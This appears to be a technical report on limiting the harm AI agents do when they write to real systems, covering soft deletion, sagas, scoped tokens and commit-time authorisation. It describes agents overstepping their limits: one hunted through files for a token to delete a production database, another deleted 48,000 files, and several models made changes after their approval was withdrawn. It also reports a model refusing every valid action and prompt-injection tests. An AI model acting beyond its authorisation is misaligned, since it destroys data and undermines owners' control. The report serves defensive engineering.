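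The agent could not put the other person back. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) cited the case as an example of specification gaming, in which an agent achieves the stated goal in a way the user did not intend. The directorate relied on ABC's report, so its notice does not confirm the story. The story rests on the user's own account, which some readers of Schneier's blog doubted.

The account of the deleted files also rests on one person's word. TechRadar's *Do not let programs run commands on your machine* reported in September on a developer who wrote on Reddit that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had deleted 48,218 files from a live project in 103 seconds. The post has since disappeared. InternetUA's *Я щось зламав* (2026) gives more detail. The developer had asked the agent to work on copies and leave the original files alone. Ten of the eleven tasks went well. The last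 involved rebuilding a test area with 614 folders that were really pointers to the live files elsewhere on the computer. During the clean-up, the agent followed the pointers and deleted the files they led to.

The developer used Git, a program that keeps the history of a project's files. The clean-up destroyed much of that history too, so Git could still list thousands of file names but had lost their contents.

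The reported deletion of a season of a Swedish reality show may not have involved an AI agent. In October, the Swedish newspaper Aftonbladet, citing unnamed sources, reported that an agent had deleted the edited second season of *The Challenge Sverige*. The production company, Mastiff, had allegedly given the agent access to its server (Gil, 2026, *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes an Entire Season of Reality TV Show*). The broadcaster, TV4, denied the report (Priestley, 2026, *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series*) and blamed human error and a failed backup (Prada, 2026, *Did AI Really Delete This Reality Show’s Entire Season*). Unless better evidence turns up, the case should not count as an agent incident.

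Nobody can work out from such cases how often agents destroy data, because no one counts the runs in which an agent cleans up a folder correctly. The count of disasters is also unreliable, since companies have reasons to keep quiet about their own and anyone who worked from headlines would have included the Swedish series. Crane lists several earlier complaints about Cursor, including one from a user who typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING" and then watched the agent run more commands, and he concludes that the pattern is clear. The complaints suggest that PocketOS was not the first to have this trouble, but they cannot show that Cursor is worse than other tools, or that an agent is worse than a tired engineer with the same access.

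What a well-documented case can show is how a loss happened and which control would have prevented it.

### Reversible, compensable and irreversible effects

An effect is reversible if someone can return the affected system to its earlier state before anybody has acted on the change. It is compensable if that is no longer possible but a second action can offset the effect with acceptable drawbacks. If neither is possible, the effect is irreversible.

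In the online shop, a wrong status in a customer's case is reversible as long as the database keeps the old value and nobody has relied on the new one. A wrong refund is compensable. The shop can charge the customer again, but the bank statement will show both the refund and the new charge, and the customer will have had the money in between. An email is irreversible once the customer has read it. A correction may limit the damage, but the customer will still know what was in the first email.

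Whether an effect can be reversed depends partly on who is trying to reverse it and when. Andrew's agent could cancel a stranger's place on the waiting list but could not restore it, because the flaw in the booking system only allowed cancellations. The gym's staff could presumably have put the person back. Once the class had taken place, though, being first on its waiting list was no use, and even the staff could only apologise or offer a place in another class.

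Recovering deleted data doesn't undo the disruption caused by losing it. PocketOS got its database back, but its customers still lost the Saturday they spent rebuilding bookings by hand. The recovery may also have created more work, because any bookings that rental companies had entered into the three-month-old copy over the weekend would have needed merging with the recovered data.

Rebuilding something is also a form of compensation, and it can take far more work than restoring a copy. TV4's series needed a complete re-edit, so it will air in 2027 instead of on 22 November.

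Rolling an agent back to an earlier release, which a later section covers, does not undo actions the agent has already taken. The older release may stop making wrong refunds, but rolling back does not recover the money already paid out.

### Keeping an effect reversible for longer

An organisation can often decide in advance whether a mistake can be undone. Abdelwahab describes Railway's approach as "make the destructive thing slow, make the recoverable thing fast". A commit point is the last moment at which a system can still refuse to make a change lasting. In these terms, the aim is to delay the commit point as long as possible after the agent's call.

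With delayed deletion, also known as soft deletion, the system hides the data when a program asks to delete it and erases it only after a set time. Until then, anyone with the right permission can cancel the deletion. Unlike a confirmation box, a delay does not depend on somebody paying attention when the program makes the request.

The delay has to be longer than the time it takes people to notice a mistake. The shop in the previous section could take three days to discover a wrong action. If an agent deleted the refund records at six on a Friday evening, a 48-hour timer would run out at six on Sunday evening, and the staff could not restore the records when they came in on Monday. A week's delay would be safer, but it would use more storage, and the shop would need an exception for personal data it must erase promptly.

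Delaying deletion has other gaps. If the agent's credential also covers permanent deletion, the agent can skip the delay. The delay also doesn't protect against overwriting, such as an agent replacing every customer's address with a blank, so the system needs to keep old versions of records as well as deleted ones. Data hidden during the delay is still missing from the running service, so PocketOS's customers would have had an outage in April even with a 48-hour delay, though a much shorter one.

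Backups protect against overwriting as well as deletion, provided that whatever destroys the original cannot also reach the copy. Crane writes, "Real backups live in a different blast radius." In the Reddit case, the Git history was not a safe backup because the same clean-up could reach it. A copy on another company's servers, under a credential that no agent holds, would have been out of reach. The organisation also has to practise restoring from the copy, since many backups are found to be faulty only when somebody needs them.

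Even a good backup lacks the work done since it was made. Suppose the shop backs up its database every midnight, the agent deletes the database at 4 p.m., and the 400 daily refunds are spread evenly over 24 hours. The backup will lack 16 hours of records, including about 267 refunds (400 × 16/24) that the payment system has already paid. If the agent starts again on the restored database, those 267 customers will appear to be still waiting for their money. Unless the payment system refuses a second refund on the same order, the agent may pay them all again, which at $50 each would cost up to $13,350. The shop should compare the restored records with the payment system's before it switches the agent back on.

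Staged changes hold an agent's work for review. On Railway, a user can collect several changes to a project, such as adding a service and removing a database, and see them as a list of differences. None takes effect until the user deploys them, and the user can discard any of them first. This suits agents because the agent can work without interruption and a person needs to review the changes only once. Staging protects the project only if every change to production has to go through this review, and the reviewer still has to notice a removed database among, for example, 30 harmless edits.

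A dry run, in which a program reports what it would do without doing it, might have caught the mistake in the Reddit clean-up. By InternetUA's figures, the agent deleted about 55,550 files when it should have deleted about 7,300. The total was more than seven times too large, so nobody would have had to read the list of files to notice. A simple rule in ordinary code, such as refusing any deletion of more than 10,000 files, would also have worked.

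The dry run has to use the same code as the real run. If the agent's dry run had skipped the pointers while the real run followed them, it would have shown 7,300 files and everyone would have thought the clean-up was safe. Files can also change between the two runs, for instance when a colleague saves new work in a folder the dry run listed as empty.

A transaction is a group of database operations that take effect together or not at all. If the shop's agent has to move a credit from one customer account to another, the database prepares both changes and makes them permanent in one step. If anything fails before that step, the database discards both, and no other program ever sees a credit that has left one account without arriving in the other. (Database engineers call this a rollback, a word this report keeps for software releases.)

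Transactions are the cleanest way to undo changes, but they work only inside systems that take part in them. Rolling back a shop's database, for example, does not recall an email that the mail server has already delivered. A database may also lock the affected records until a transaction ends, so an agent that waits two hours for an employee's approval in the middle of one could keep everyone else out of those records the whole time.

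### Sagas

Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem dealt with long transactions in *Sagas*, a paper from 1987. They split the long transaction into a series of short ones, T₁ to Tₙ, each of which takes effect at once and releases its locks. The designer also writes a compensating transaction Cᵢ for each step that may later need undoing. The system then guarantees one of two outcomes. Either every step completes,

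T₁, T₂, …, Tₙ

or the series stops after some step j, with j smaller than n, and the system compensates the completed steps in reverse order:

T₁, T₂, …, Tⱼ, Cⱼ, …, C₂, C₁

The compensating step reverses the effect of the original step but does not necessarily restore the exact earlier state. If one program reserves a seat on a flight and another then reserves a second seat, cancelling the first reservation should free one seat. Restoring the seat count from before the first reservation would also erase the second reservation.

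Engineers now apply the same idea across separate services, where a single transaction is impossible. Suppose the shop's agent handles a lost parcel in three steps: it refunds $40, emails the customer to confirm the refund, and closes the order in the customer's account. The account system rejects the third step because an employee sent a replacement parcel that morning. The customer will get both the money and the goods unless the shop undoes the refund.

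| Step | Compensation | What remains afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Refund $40 to the customer's card | Charge the card $40 | Two entries on the statement, or a debt if the charge fails |
| Email the customer to confirm the refund | Send a correction | The customer has read the first email and may have acted on it |
| Close the order | None, because the change never took effect | Nothing |

The reverse order happens to be polite here, because the correction goes out first and the customer learns about the mistake before the charge appears.

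Either compensation can fail. The card may have expired, or the shop may have no right to charge it again without the customer's consent. If the connection drops after the software sends the charge, the shop may not know whether it worked. Trying again could charge the customer $40 twice, and giving up could leave the shop $40 short. The usual remedy is to attach a unique reference to each charge, so that the payment system recognises a repeat and ignores it. If the charge still cannot go through, a person has to take over, and the saga's guarantee no longer holds.

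The shop also needs to record completed steps outside the model's context window. If the agent crashes after sending the email, a separate program can read the record and finish the job.

That program should be ordinary code, with each compensation written in advance. Abdelwahab observes that a person who notices a mistake stops and asks for help, while an agent tends to keep going and sometimes makes things worse. This generalises from a hosting company's experience, and there are exceptions: according to InternetUA, the agent that deleted the 48,000 files told its user to stop and read, because it had broken something. But a shop cannot count on an agent to report its mistakes, and an agent that has just misjudged a refund is a poor choice to improvise the repair.

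Rearranging the steps helps more than any compensation. If the agent closes the order first, the account system rejects the change before the agent issues a refund or emails the customer. If the order closes but the refund fails, the shop only has to reopen the order in its own database. The email comes last because nobody can take it back. In general, reversible steps should come first, then compensable ones, then irreversible ones. Some tasks do not allow this sequence, for instance when the customer has to agree by email before the shop can do anything else.

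### What compensation cannot reach

Compensation acts on the systems an organisation controls or can send requests to, but it does not undo what other people have learned or done in the meantime. In the refund example, the customer may have read the confirmation at noon and bought the same item elsewhere by one o'clock. The correction at two then leaves them with two of the item and a $40 charge. The shop could pay for the return, but that is a new decision about what the customer deserves, and no designer could have written it in advance as C₂.

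Other programs can also act on the intermediate state. A saga makes each step visible as soon as it completes, unlike a transaction, which hides everything until the end. If the accounts department exports the day's figures between the refund and the new charge, the export will contain a refund that the shop later reverses. Reversing the refund does not correct the export, and somebody has to know the export exists to correct it.

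A compensating action also cannot reverse a disclosure. If the agent had sent the confirmation to the wrong address, it could ask the stranger to delete it in a second email, but could not make them do so.

### Are these ordinary operations failures?

Many engineers see old mistakes in these cases. One reader of the Tom's Hardware report asked why anyone would let an agent run `volumeDelete` at all. According to an automated summary of the Reddit discussion, quoted by InternetUA, the community blamed the developer for ignoring basic practices.

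They are largely right about the causes. Long before there were agents, companies left powerful tokens in forgotten files, used deletion commands that took effect immediately, stored backups with the data, and had staff who mistook production for staging. The gym's booking system did not check whether a user owned the reservation they were cancelling, which is one of the most common flaws in web software. According to *Un agent IA Claude Code aurait supprimé en seulement 103 secondes*, an article on the French site Developpez.com, the files were lost because a clean-up script failed to recognise certain Windows links. Programmers have been writing scripts with that bug for decades. If TV4's explanation is true, people lost an entire season of television without an agent being involved.

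Speed is not new either. A faulty script can delete a database in nine seconds too.

Unlike a script, the agent at PocketOS searched for a way to carry out the deletion. A script uses the credential its author gave it and stops with an error if that credential does not work. The agent met an error, chose deletion as the remedy, and looked through unrelated files until it found a token that would let it proceed. Crane's token might have sat in that file for years without doing harm, because no program had a reason to open the file and use the token for something else. The gym case, if it happened as reported, follows the same pattern. The check had presumably been missing for some time, and an ordinary member using the website would not have noticed, but the agent found the gap while trying to carry out its user's request. In the Reddit case, the agent wrote the clean-up script just as freely,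 with no colleague to review it before it ran.

The objection points to the right fixes, which are familiar ones such as narrower tokens, delayed deletion and separate backups, but it is a poor guide to how urgent they are. An organisation that has lived with an old weakness for ten years without an accident cannot assume that the next year will be the same once agents are working on the affected systems. Nobody knows how much more often such weaknesses now cause harm, for the same reason that nobody knows the failure rate.

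Agents also weaken the case for leaving safeguards off an API. Railway had put its 48-hour delay on the dashboard, because people click the wrong button, but not on the API, which was usually called by scripts written for a specific purpose and expected to run immediately. An agent improvises as a person does, but it can send its requests through the API, where there was no delay. This gap matters to a hosting company even if none of its own staff use agents, because its customers may.

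## Authorising a single write

The agent at PocketOS found a genuine token whose scope included deleting volumes. Railway's software checked only the token's validity and scope before erasing the database. Nobody had asked the agent to delete anything, and nobody at PocketOS had approved the deletion, but the software had no way to check for either.

### Credential, permission, task and approval

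Software often treats a valid credential as proof that a write is authorised. Four separate conditions can matter:

- A valid credential shows which program is making the request. The payment system recognises the refund agent's token, and the token has not expired.
- A permitted action is one that the credential's scope and the receiving system's rules allow, such as a refund of up to $50.
- An assigned task is work that someone entitled to ask for it has given the agent, such as settling a lost parcel on order 1182.
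- An approval of one exact effect is a decision that this particular change may happen, for instance a refund of $40 to this customer for this order.

A person does not need to approve every write. A shop that makes 400 refunds a day can authorise them under a standing rule, as long as someone has recorded what the rule covers.

| | Patching agent | Support agent with stored permissions | Coding agent |
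|---|---|---|---|
| Valid credential | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Permitted action | Yes, through broad write access to files | Allowed at start-up, not checked since | May propose a change, may not merge it |
| Assigned task | Patching, but the employee had no right to order the log deletion | None that covers the attacker's requests | Fixing a bug |
| Approval of the exact effect | None for the log deletion | None | Left to whoever merges the change |

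The patching agent in the Australian Signals Directorate's guidance installed a security update and cleared the firewall's logs because an employee asked for both. A check that compared the agent's actions with its instructions would have found no discrepancy, but the employee had no right to request the log deletion. The company needs a list of what employees may request through the agent, which should include updates but not log deletion. Limiting the agent to what the requester could do alone would block too much, because the company has the agent to do work, such as installing updates on every device, that an ordinary employee presumably cannot.

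In the directorate's support scenario, an attacker compromised a scheduling component, and the agent kept relying on permission decisions it had stored earlier. The guidance recommends checking permissions at each call instead of once at start-up, since the reasons for a stored "allow" may no longer hold. But a fresh check alone would not have been enough, because the organisation had given the component broad access and the check would have given the same answer. The check also has to take into account which customer's ticket the request serves.

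OpenAI's coding agent handles authorisation best. It may open a draft pull request, a proposed change that waits for review, but the repository's rules stop it from merging. A reviewer gives the approval, which covers only the code they read. If the agent adds another change after the review, the approval does not cover that change.

Such a rule has to cover the result, because an agent that lacks one tool may reach the same result with another. In *AuthorityLens*, Chen, Jing and colleagues (2026) listed 599 outcomes, such as deleting a file outside the project, and worked out which people or agents could bring about each one under 13 configurations of three coding agents. OpenCode's Plan mode removes the main agent's ordinary file editor but leaves it the command line. That agent could still produce the same 537 outcomes on its own as in the normal Build mode.

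In the more cautious modes of OpenAI's Codex, 597 outcomes were available, but 279 of them needed a second party, either the user or a reviewing model. Full Access mode added only two outcomes, but it let the agent bring about those 279 alone. Comparing the modes by the number of available outcomes would therefore miss how much more the agent could do alone under Full Access.

### Credentials that fit one task

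A credential can carry some information about the task. In the arrangement OpenAI describes, the platform creates a task token, which records who started the work, which agent is doing it and for what purpose. The agent's software later exchanges this token for narrower, short-lived credentials.

Suppose an employee asks the shop's agent to resolve the lost parcel on order 1182. When the agent is ready to issue a refund, its harness sends the task token to an authorisation server, the service that issues credentials. The server checks the request and returns a token that is valid for five minutes and allows one refund of up to $40 on that order. The email system would reject this token, and so would the payment system if the agent tried to refund a different order.

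The OAuth standard calls this step token exchange. *AI Identity* (2026) describes a version in which the agent presents its own credential together with the user's token, and the new token names the user and the agent in separate fields, so the payment system can check both. If the agent used the employee's token instead, the payment system could not tell the agent from the employee. Some organisations go further and keep the underlying credentials in a vault. The agent holds only a reference, and the vault either makes the call itself or returns a token that works for that call alone.

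Agents also hand work to other agents, and each handover should narrow the permissions. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) describes two ways to do this. With token exchange, the agent asks the server for a token that carries fewer permissions and passes that on. With the token formats Macaroons and Biscuits, the holder can add a restriction, such as "order 1182 only", without contacting the server. The cryptography prevents later holders from widening the permissions. But *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) notes that the original choice of scope may depend on a model, and cryptography does not correct a bad choice.

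Standard token exchange can record who acted for whom, but according to *Bounded Agents* (2026) it does not itself compute and enforce a narrower scope at every handover. A token that permits reading documents and sending email also does not prevent an agent from emailing a confidential document to a stranger. The ShareLeak attack combined two permitted operations in this way.

Expiry times are also only a rough indication of whether a task is finished. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) uses "authorization decay" for permission that was right when someone gave it but has since become stale or too broad. If lifetimes are very short, people who have to renew permission constantly start granting it permanently. Cancelling the token may not help, because, as *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (2026) points out, it may already have been used to create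 another token or to start a job that never checks it again.

Two minutes after the shop's server issues the refund token, the courier might report that the parcel has arrived. The token remains valid for three more minutes, so the payment system will still accept it.

### Approvals that do not match the write

*Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) collects 17 security advisories about the coding tools Cursor and Claude Code and the personal agent OpenClaw. Each describes a lasting effect that went beyond what a user or operator had approved. The vendors have fixed all the reported flaws.

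In five cases, something changed between the approval and the action. For instance, OpenClaw would run a script the user had approved even if someone had since rewritten the file. In the other 12, the approval had never covered what happened. One OpenClaw fault left some of a command's arguments out of the text shown to the user. In Claude Code, a user could approve a plugin at a fixed version but get the latest code from a branch with the same name.

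The approval was still in force in those 12 cases, so checking this again would not have caught them. Thirteen of the 17 advisories concern OpenClaw, and Santos-Grueiro included only faults that a vendor had fixed. The collection therefore shows that both kinds of fault reach users, but it is weak evidence of how often they do.

### Commit-time authorisation

Santos-Grueiro proposes deciding whether to authorise a write at the commit point, just before the change becomes lasting. Up to five kinds of evidence must be valid at that point.

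| Evidence | What it establishes | Example for a refund |
|---|---|---|
| Grant | Someone entitled to do so has permitted this exact effect, and the permission is still in force | A manager's approval of $40 on order 1182 |
| Premise | A fact behind the permission is still true | The order still counts as lost |
| Dependency | An earlier step has finished | The fraud check is complete |
| Binding | The request about to run is the effect that the grant names | Same order, same amount, same customer |
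| Eligibility | The route by which the request arrived is still open | Nobody has cancelled the agent's run |

Every policy must require a grant and a binding. The other three depend on the type of write. Together, the pieces of evidence for one write form a justification, and the rule is that at least one justification must be complete and current at the commit point:

Valid(Π, x, J) ≡ Shape(Π, J) ∧ Trusted(Π, J) ∧ Coherent(J) ∧ Live(σ, g, c) ∧ Current(σ, P) ∧ Ready(σ, O) ∧ Bound(b, c) ∧ Eligible(σ, e)

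CTA(Π, x, 𝒞) ≡ ∃J ∈ 𝒞 : Valid(Π, x, J)

The sign ≡ means "holds exactly when", ∧ means "and", and ∃J ∈ 𝒞 means "there is at least one J in 𝒞". CTA stands for commit-time authorisation. The other symbols are:

- c is the exact effect: an identifier, a target, an operation and a digest, which is a short fingerprint of the request's contents.
- σ is the true state of the systems involved, and x is the pair (σ, c).
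- Π is the policy, which lists the evidence this type of write needs and who may issue each kind.
- J is one candidate justification, made up of a grant g, premises P, dependencies O, a binding b and eligibility e.
- 𝒞 is the set of all the justifications on offer.

The Shape condition requires the justification J to contain each kind of evidence in the policy exactly once. The Trusted condition requires each piece to come from an issuer that the policy accepts for that kind. The Coherent condition requires every piece to name J, so that nobody can assemble a justification from parts of other justifications. The remaining five conditions test the grant, premises, dependencies, binding and eligibility in turn.

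### Tickets 42 and 99

The need for coherence becomes clear when two approvals overlap. In Santos-Grueiro's example, an agent tries to change the status of ticket 42. Approval 3, given when the ticket was at version 7, permits the change. Suppose, for illustration, that version 7 records a lost parcel and the agent's change would mark the ticket "refund due".

Withdrawing approval 3 does not change the ticket, so a check of the ticket's version alone still matches the expected version 7 and allows the write. Commit-time authorisation rejects the write because the approval is no longer valid.

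If the agent's request names ticket 99 instead, every fact is still current, because approval 3 is in force and neither ticket has changed. But the binding fails because the approval is for ticket 42.

Suppose the customer then adds a note saying that a neighbour has the parcel, which moves ticket 42 to version 8. A second manager reads the note, gives approval 4 for version 8, and then withdraws approval 4, but nobody has withdrawn approval 3.

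| | Approval 3 | Approval 4 | Mixture of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grant still in force | Yes | No | Yes, from approval 3 |
| Names the ticket's current version | No, version 7 | Yes, version 8 | Yes, from approval 4 |
| Sufficient | No | No | No, because the parts name different justifications |

Software that checks the conditions one at a time would accept the mixture, because it would find a live approval for ticket 42 and a genuine statement that the approved version is the current one. But the only manager whose approval still stands was reviewing a case of a lost parcel, and the manager who knew about the neighbour rejected the change.

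A single justification should contain every kind of evidence, and the mistake is to check only that each kind exists somewhere. This rule also prevents unnecessary refusals. If approval 4 were still in force, it would be sufficient on its own, no matter how stale approval 3 was.

None of the 17 advisories involves such a mixture. It appears only in test cases that Santos-Grueiro constructed, so nobody knows whether it has caused harm in practice.

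### Checking and writing in one step

If the check and the write are separate steps, someone can withdraw the approval in between. The receiving system therefore has to do both in a single operation that nothing can interrupt. This is easy when one service holds both the approvals and the tickets, because it can briefly lock them.

When separate services hold the approvals and the tickets, the approval service issues a reservation, which is a short-lived, single-use permission for one exact change. The ticket service uses it up as it makes the change. A reservation can outlast the approval behind it. In one of Santos-Grueiro's tests, the approval service issued a reservation at tick 10 of a simulated clock, to expire at tick 12. After someone withdrew the approval at tick 11, the reservation still worked until tick 12, and the system refused it at tick 13. An organisation with separate services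 therefore has to decide how many seconds a reservation may keep working after its approval is withdrawn.

Santos-Grueiro proved the main properties in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. If all writes go through the protected system and each check happens together with its write, every accepted write has a complete justification under the policy.

### Can the agent do the checking?

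Instead of using these protections, an organisation could try telling the agent to make sure its approval is still valid. Santos-Grueiro tested five models on 18 tasks, with a prompt stating that the agent may make a change only while the approval and its conditions still hold. During each affected run, the approval or one of the facts behind it changed. Some agents got no signal, some received a notice, and some had a tool for looking up the current status. The table shows how many runs without protection ended with the task complete and an unauthorised change in place.

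| Model | No signal | Notice | Status tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 |

The figures for Fable leave out runs in which Anthropic's service declined to answer, so they are not fully comparable with the rest.

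The "no signal" column overstates the models' carelessness, because in 22 of the 36 runs the agent's ordinary tools could not have revealed the change. In the other 14, the agent could have detected it by rereading the record, but GPT still made 8 unauthorised changes, Sonnet 9 and Gemma 13.

Notices worked very well for the three strongest models. A status tool helped only the models that used it. GPT checked the status after the change in 34 of 36 runs, and Sonnet did so in 12. A notice can help only if it arrives before the final write. Twelve of Qwen's 15 failures with notices happened because it sent the final write together with the preparatory step, before any notice could reach it. A stronger model would have the same problem if someone withdrew the approval just after the model's last check.

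Ordinary success scores do not detect unauthorised changes. Santos-Grueiro also ran three customer-service tasks from τ-bench and withdrew permission just before the agent's first change. Four of the five models made the change anyway in all three tasks, and the benchmark gave them full marks because it only compares the final database with the expected one.

An agent can invalidate one of its own approvals by making another change first. In a test with LangChain, a common toolkit for building agents, all five models sent two changes to the same ticket in one message, both approved at version 7. The first change moved the ticket to version 8, so the second no longer had a valid approval. LangChain's normal approval feature still applied the second change, while a protected version of the feature refused it. After the refusal, three of the models obtained a new approval, and a fourth read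 the ticket again and stopped.

### Twelve withdrawn releases

In a more realistic experiment, Santos-Grueiro used the open-source coding agent OpenHands to fix old bugs in Requests, a widely used Python library, run the tests and publish the result. After the agent had read its approval to publish to production, the owner withdrew that approval without telling the agent.

GPT, Sonnet and Fable attempted a total of 12 releases whose approval had been withdrawn. All 12 went through when the system checked only the state of the code. With commit-time authorisation, none did, while all 12 releases with a live approval still succeeded. This contrast is less impressive than it looks, because a check on the code alone could not have stopped a release for lack of approval.

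The agents' behaviour after a refusal is more informative. In 11 of the 12 protected runs they published to the staging environment, for which they had a separate approval, and in the other they stopped. The agent at PocketOS instead responded to an error by looking for another credential. The test's instructions named staging as the fallback, which probably explains much of the difference, and an organisation can easily do the same. The two smaller models published in only 2 of 32 runs, so the test provides little evidence of how they handle a refusal.

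Santos-Grueiro's prototype, CommitGate, adds little delay. It took 0.17 to 0.63 milliseconds longer to decide than a simpler program checking the same evidence, and added less than a millisecond on average to a complete process of 47 to 57 milliseconds, which included getting and using a reservation. The simpler program also checked approvals, so these figures measure only the delay added by this particular checker. A receiving system that applies the full rule itself is just as safe without CommitGate.

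### What the guarantee excludes

The guarantee covers only the facts in the policy. If the shop forgets to require a completed fraud check, a refund without one will pass. The guarantee also covers only writes that go through the protected system, so an agent with a command line like the one in OpenCode's Plan mode may be able to bypass it.

The check also assumes that approval issuers are honest. An attacker who controls the approval service can approve anything. If a manager approves a refund because of the agent's false summary, the system will accept the approval because it is live and covers that exact effect. The check cannot take back information that the agent disclosed before reaching the commit point.

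The guarantee does not include getting the work done. If the approval service is down, the system refuses legitimate writes along with the rest.

CONTINUITY, a competing design, rechecks the original approval when it makes the write, so it catches a withdrawal that one of Santos-Grueiro's reservations would miss. But in the comparison that showed this, it also let an approval for version 7 of a ticket apply to version 8. The paper on another competing design reports that about 45% of commits were invalid in a rebuilt version of Santos-Grueiro's commit-time check. Santos-Grueiro replies that the rebuilt version used a different policy and receiving system. It is therefore unclear how well independent implementations perform.

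### Tracking where each value came from

Commit-time authorisation does not check why the agent chose a particular order or amount. This matters most when a standing rule supplies the approval, because a $40 refund that falls within the rule is approved whether the agent chose the order for a good reason or followed a planted instruction.

Context-to-Execution Integrity, the earlier system from Santos-Grueiro, traces each value back to whatever influenced it. Fields that determine what an action does, such as the tool, the recipient or the approval status, are protected. A value from text that an attacker could have written can fill a protected field only after trusted code has checked it and released it for that field alone. The shop's code could take an order number from a customer's ticket, confirm that the order belongs to that customer, and release it for the order field. The words "approved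 by the manager" could never fill the approval field, but the agent could quote them in a comment.

The system also requires authorisation for the exact effect and a single-use permission to make the call. It ties all three to one description of the action, so editing the description later invalidates them. In 192 constructed cases, the full system let no unauthorised action run, while checking only the format of requests let one run every time.

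This protection takes a lot of preparation. Someone had to classify 149 fields across 24 types of endpoint, and the first audit of the policies found 18 faults, half of them serious. The evidence is also weaker for models that a provider hosts. A company running its own model can control which text influences each protected field as the model generates it, but a company using a hosted model can control only which text it sends.

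### Mandatory access control

Under mandatory access control, an administrator sets rules that programs and ordinary users cannot waive. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to agents through a system called SEAgent.

SEAgent gives every tool fixed labels. The labels record whether the tool acts on local, external or physical things, whether it reads, writes or executes, how sensitive its action is, and whether its output is private or trustworthy. As the agent works, SEAgent builds a graph of which tools, agents and databases have passed information to which others. Before each call, it checks the graph against its rules. One sample rule blocks a write of moderate or high sensitivity if unfiltered text from an external tool has reached it. Another stops sensitive personal data from reaching the email tool.

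With correct labels, no attack succeeded against SEAgent on AgentDojo, a benchmark of prompt injection, compared with 39% against an unprotected agent. The test of one agent misusing another was a single case study. SEAgent allows any action that no rule covers, whereas Context-to-Execution Integrity rejects fields it does not recognise. When a rule requires SEAgent to ask the user instead of blocking, the user can permanently allow that pattern, which is odd in a mandatory system.

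The sample rules would not have saved the firewall logs. They apply to information from tools, databases and untrusted agents, but the instruction to delete the logs came from an employee. The company would have needed its own rule for log files.

Labels are too coarse for the shop's refund agent. If the shop labels its ticket search as external and unfiltered, the sample rule blocks every refund that follows from reading a ticket. If it labels the search as local, because the tickets are in its own database, the rule does not stop a planted instruction. The shop could set SEAgent to require an employee's approval instead of blocking, but employees would then have to make 400 decisions a day. The approach suits agents whose sensitive actions do not normally depend on what strangers write.

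### Legitimate work that the checks stop

All three approaches sometimes stop work that should go ahead. Their tests differ too much for a ranking.

| Approach | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Commit-time authorisation | LangChain tasks in which an irrelevant field changed | 16 needless refusals across five models |
| Context-to-Execution Integrity | 400 coding tasks | 231 completed safely |
| SEAgent | API-Bank, a set of everyday tool-using tasks | No false alarms with one or two tools, 5.13% with three or more |

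Commit-time authorisation refused none of the routine writes in the 18-task study. The 16 refusals in Santos-Grueiro's LangChain test came from a policy that tied each approval to the whole ticket, so a change to a field the agent had never read made the approval stale. The problem is worse for busy records, where many programs may try to write at once. When 16 programs tried to change the same record, one succeeded and the other 15 had to start again because the first write had changed the version.

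Of the 169 tasks left unfinished under Context-to-Execution Integrity, 73 failed because the software could not parse the model's output, 61 because the change never received authorisation for its effect, and 35 because the change ran but did not complete the task. Any good work that the check stopped is most likely among the 61, although some of those changes may have deserved refusal. Santos-Grueiro did not run the same tasks without protection, so the number that would have failed anyway is unknown.

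SEAgent's 5.13% comes from two tasks. In both, the agent looked something up on Wikipedia and then tried to record health data or book an appointment, and the rule against external text blocked it. Ji and colleagues suggest labelling Wikipedia as trusted, which would remove the false alarms but also let in anything planted there. Performance suffered more in a second test, with SEAgent's memory feature switched on. Overall accuracy was 68.29%, against 72.97% for an unprotected agent, which the paper calls a modest difference, but on tasks with two tools accuracy fell from 74% to 50%.

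Relying on the model's caution can also block valid actions. In another of Santos-Grueiro's experiments, models saw the result of a validity check and had to commit or abort. GPT went ahead with only 4 of 215 invalid actions, but it also aborted all 54 valid ones because it would not commit without another check, which the experiment did not allow.

The shop can avoid many needless refusals by tying a refund approval to the order, the amount and the delivery status instead of the whole ticket. Correcting the spelling of the customer's name would then no longer block the refund. However, the note about the neighbour would not block it either, unless someone had also updated the delivery status.

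## When to let an agent write, and who answers for it

Before the agent starts issuing refunds, the shop has to assign people to decide which ones it may issue alone and to answer for the wrong ones. These duties didn't matter much while the agent only searched cases, because employees could look up cases by hand if the search broke. An agent that issues refunds can pay out $25,000 a day, including weekends.

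### Who does what

OpenAI advises keeping an inventory that names an accountable owner for each agent, along with its purpose, the systems it can reach and the actions it can take. It also recommends writing down who responds when something goes wrong, how to stop the agent and what has to happen before it resumes. At the shop, the duties might look like this:

| Duty | Person | What they do |
|---|---|---|
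| Owner | Head of support | Sets the agent's purpose and limits, and answers for its losses |
| Approver | Senior support employee | Accepts or rejects each refund above the limit |
| On call | Engineer on a rota, weekends included | Stops the agent and cancels its credentials |
| Recovery | Accounts manager | Finds the wrong refunds, recovers what the shop can and corrects the records |
| Changes to access | Owner and head of security together | Widen the agent's limits under a written rule |

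The owner should not also be the approver. The head of support benefits when refunds go out quickly, so someone with less at stake should judge the doubtful ones. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies say that designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval. If the agent decided when to ask, a well-written ticket could persuade it not to.

The on-call engineer has the most influence on the worst case. The possible loss of $75,000 calculated earlier is based on wrong refunds going unnoticed for three days. Having an engineer on call shortens that time only if something alerts them, such as a message when refunds pass 40 an hour. The engineer also needs permission to stop the agent without first reaching the owner.

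OpenAI holds that whoever deploys an agent remains responsible for what it does. This position benefits OpenAI, which sells models, but it is also practical. For example, only a shop that deploys an agent can set its own refund limit. On a shared platform, a central team takes over some of the deployer's duties.

### Agency and autonomy

*A governance framework for building trustworthy agentic AI*, from Amazon's cloud-computing business AWS, distinguishes two ways an organisation can give an agent more power. It can increase the agent's agency, which is the range of actions the agent may take, or its autonomy, which is how much the agent decides without a person.

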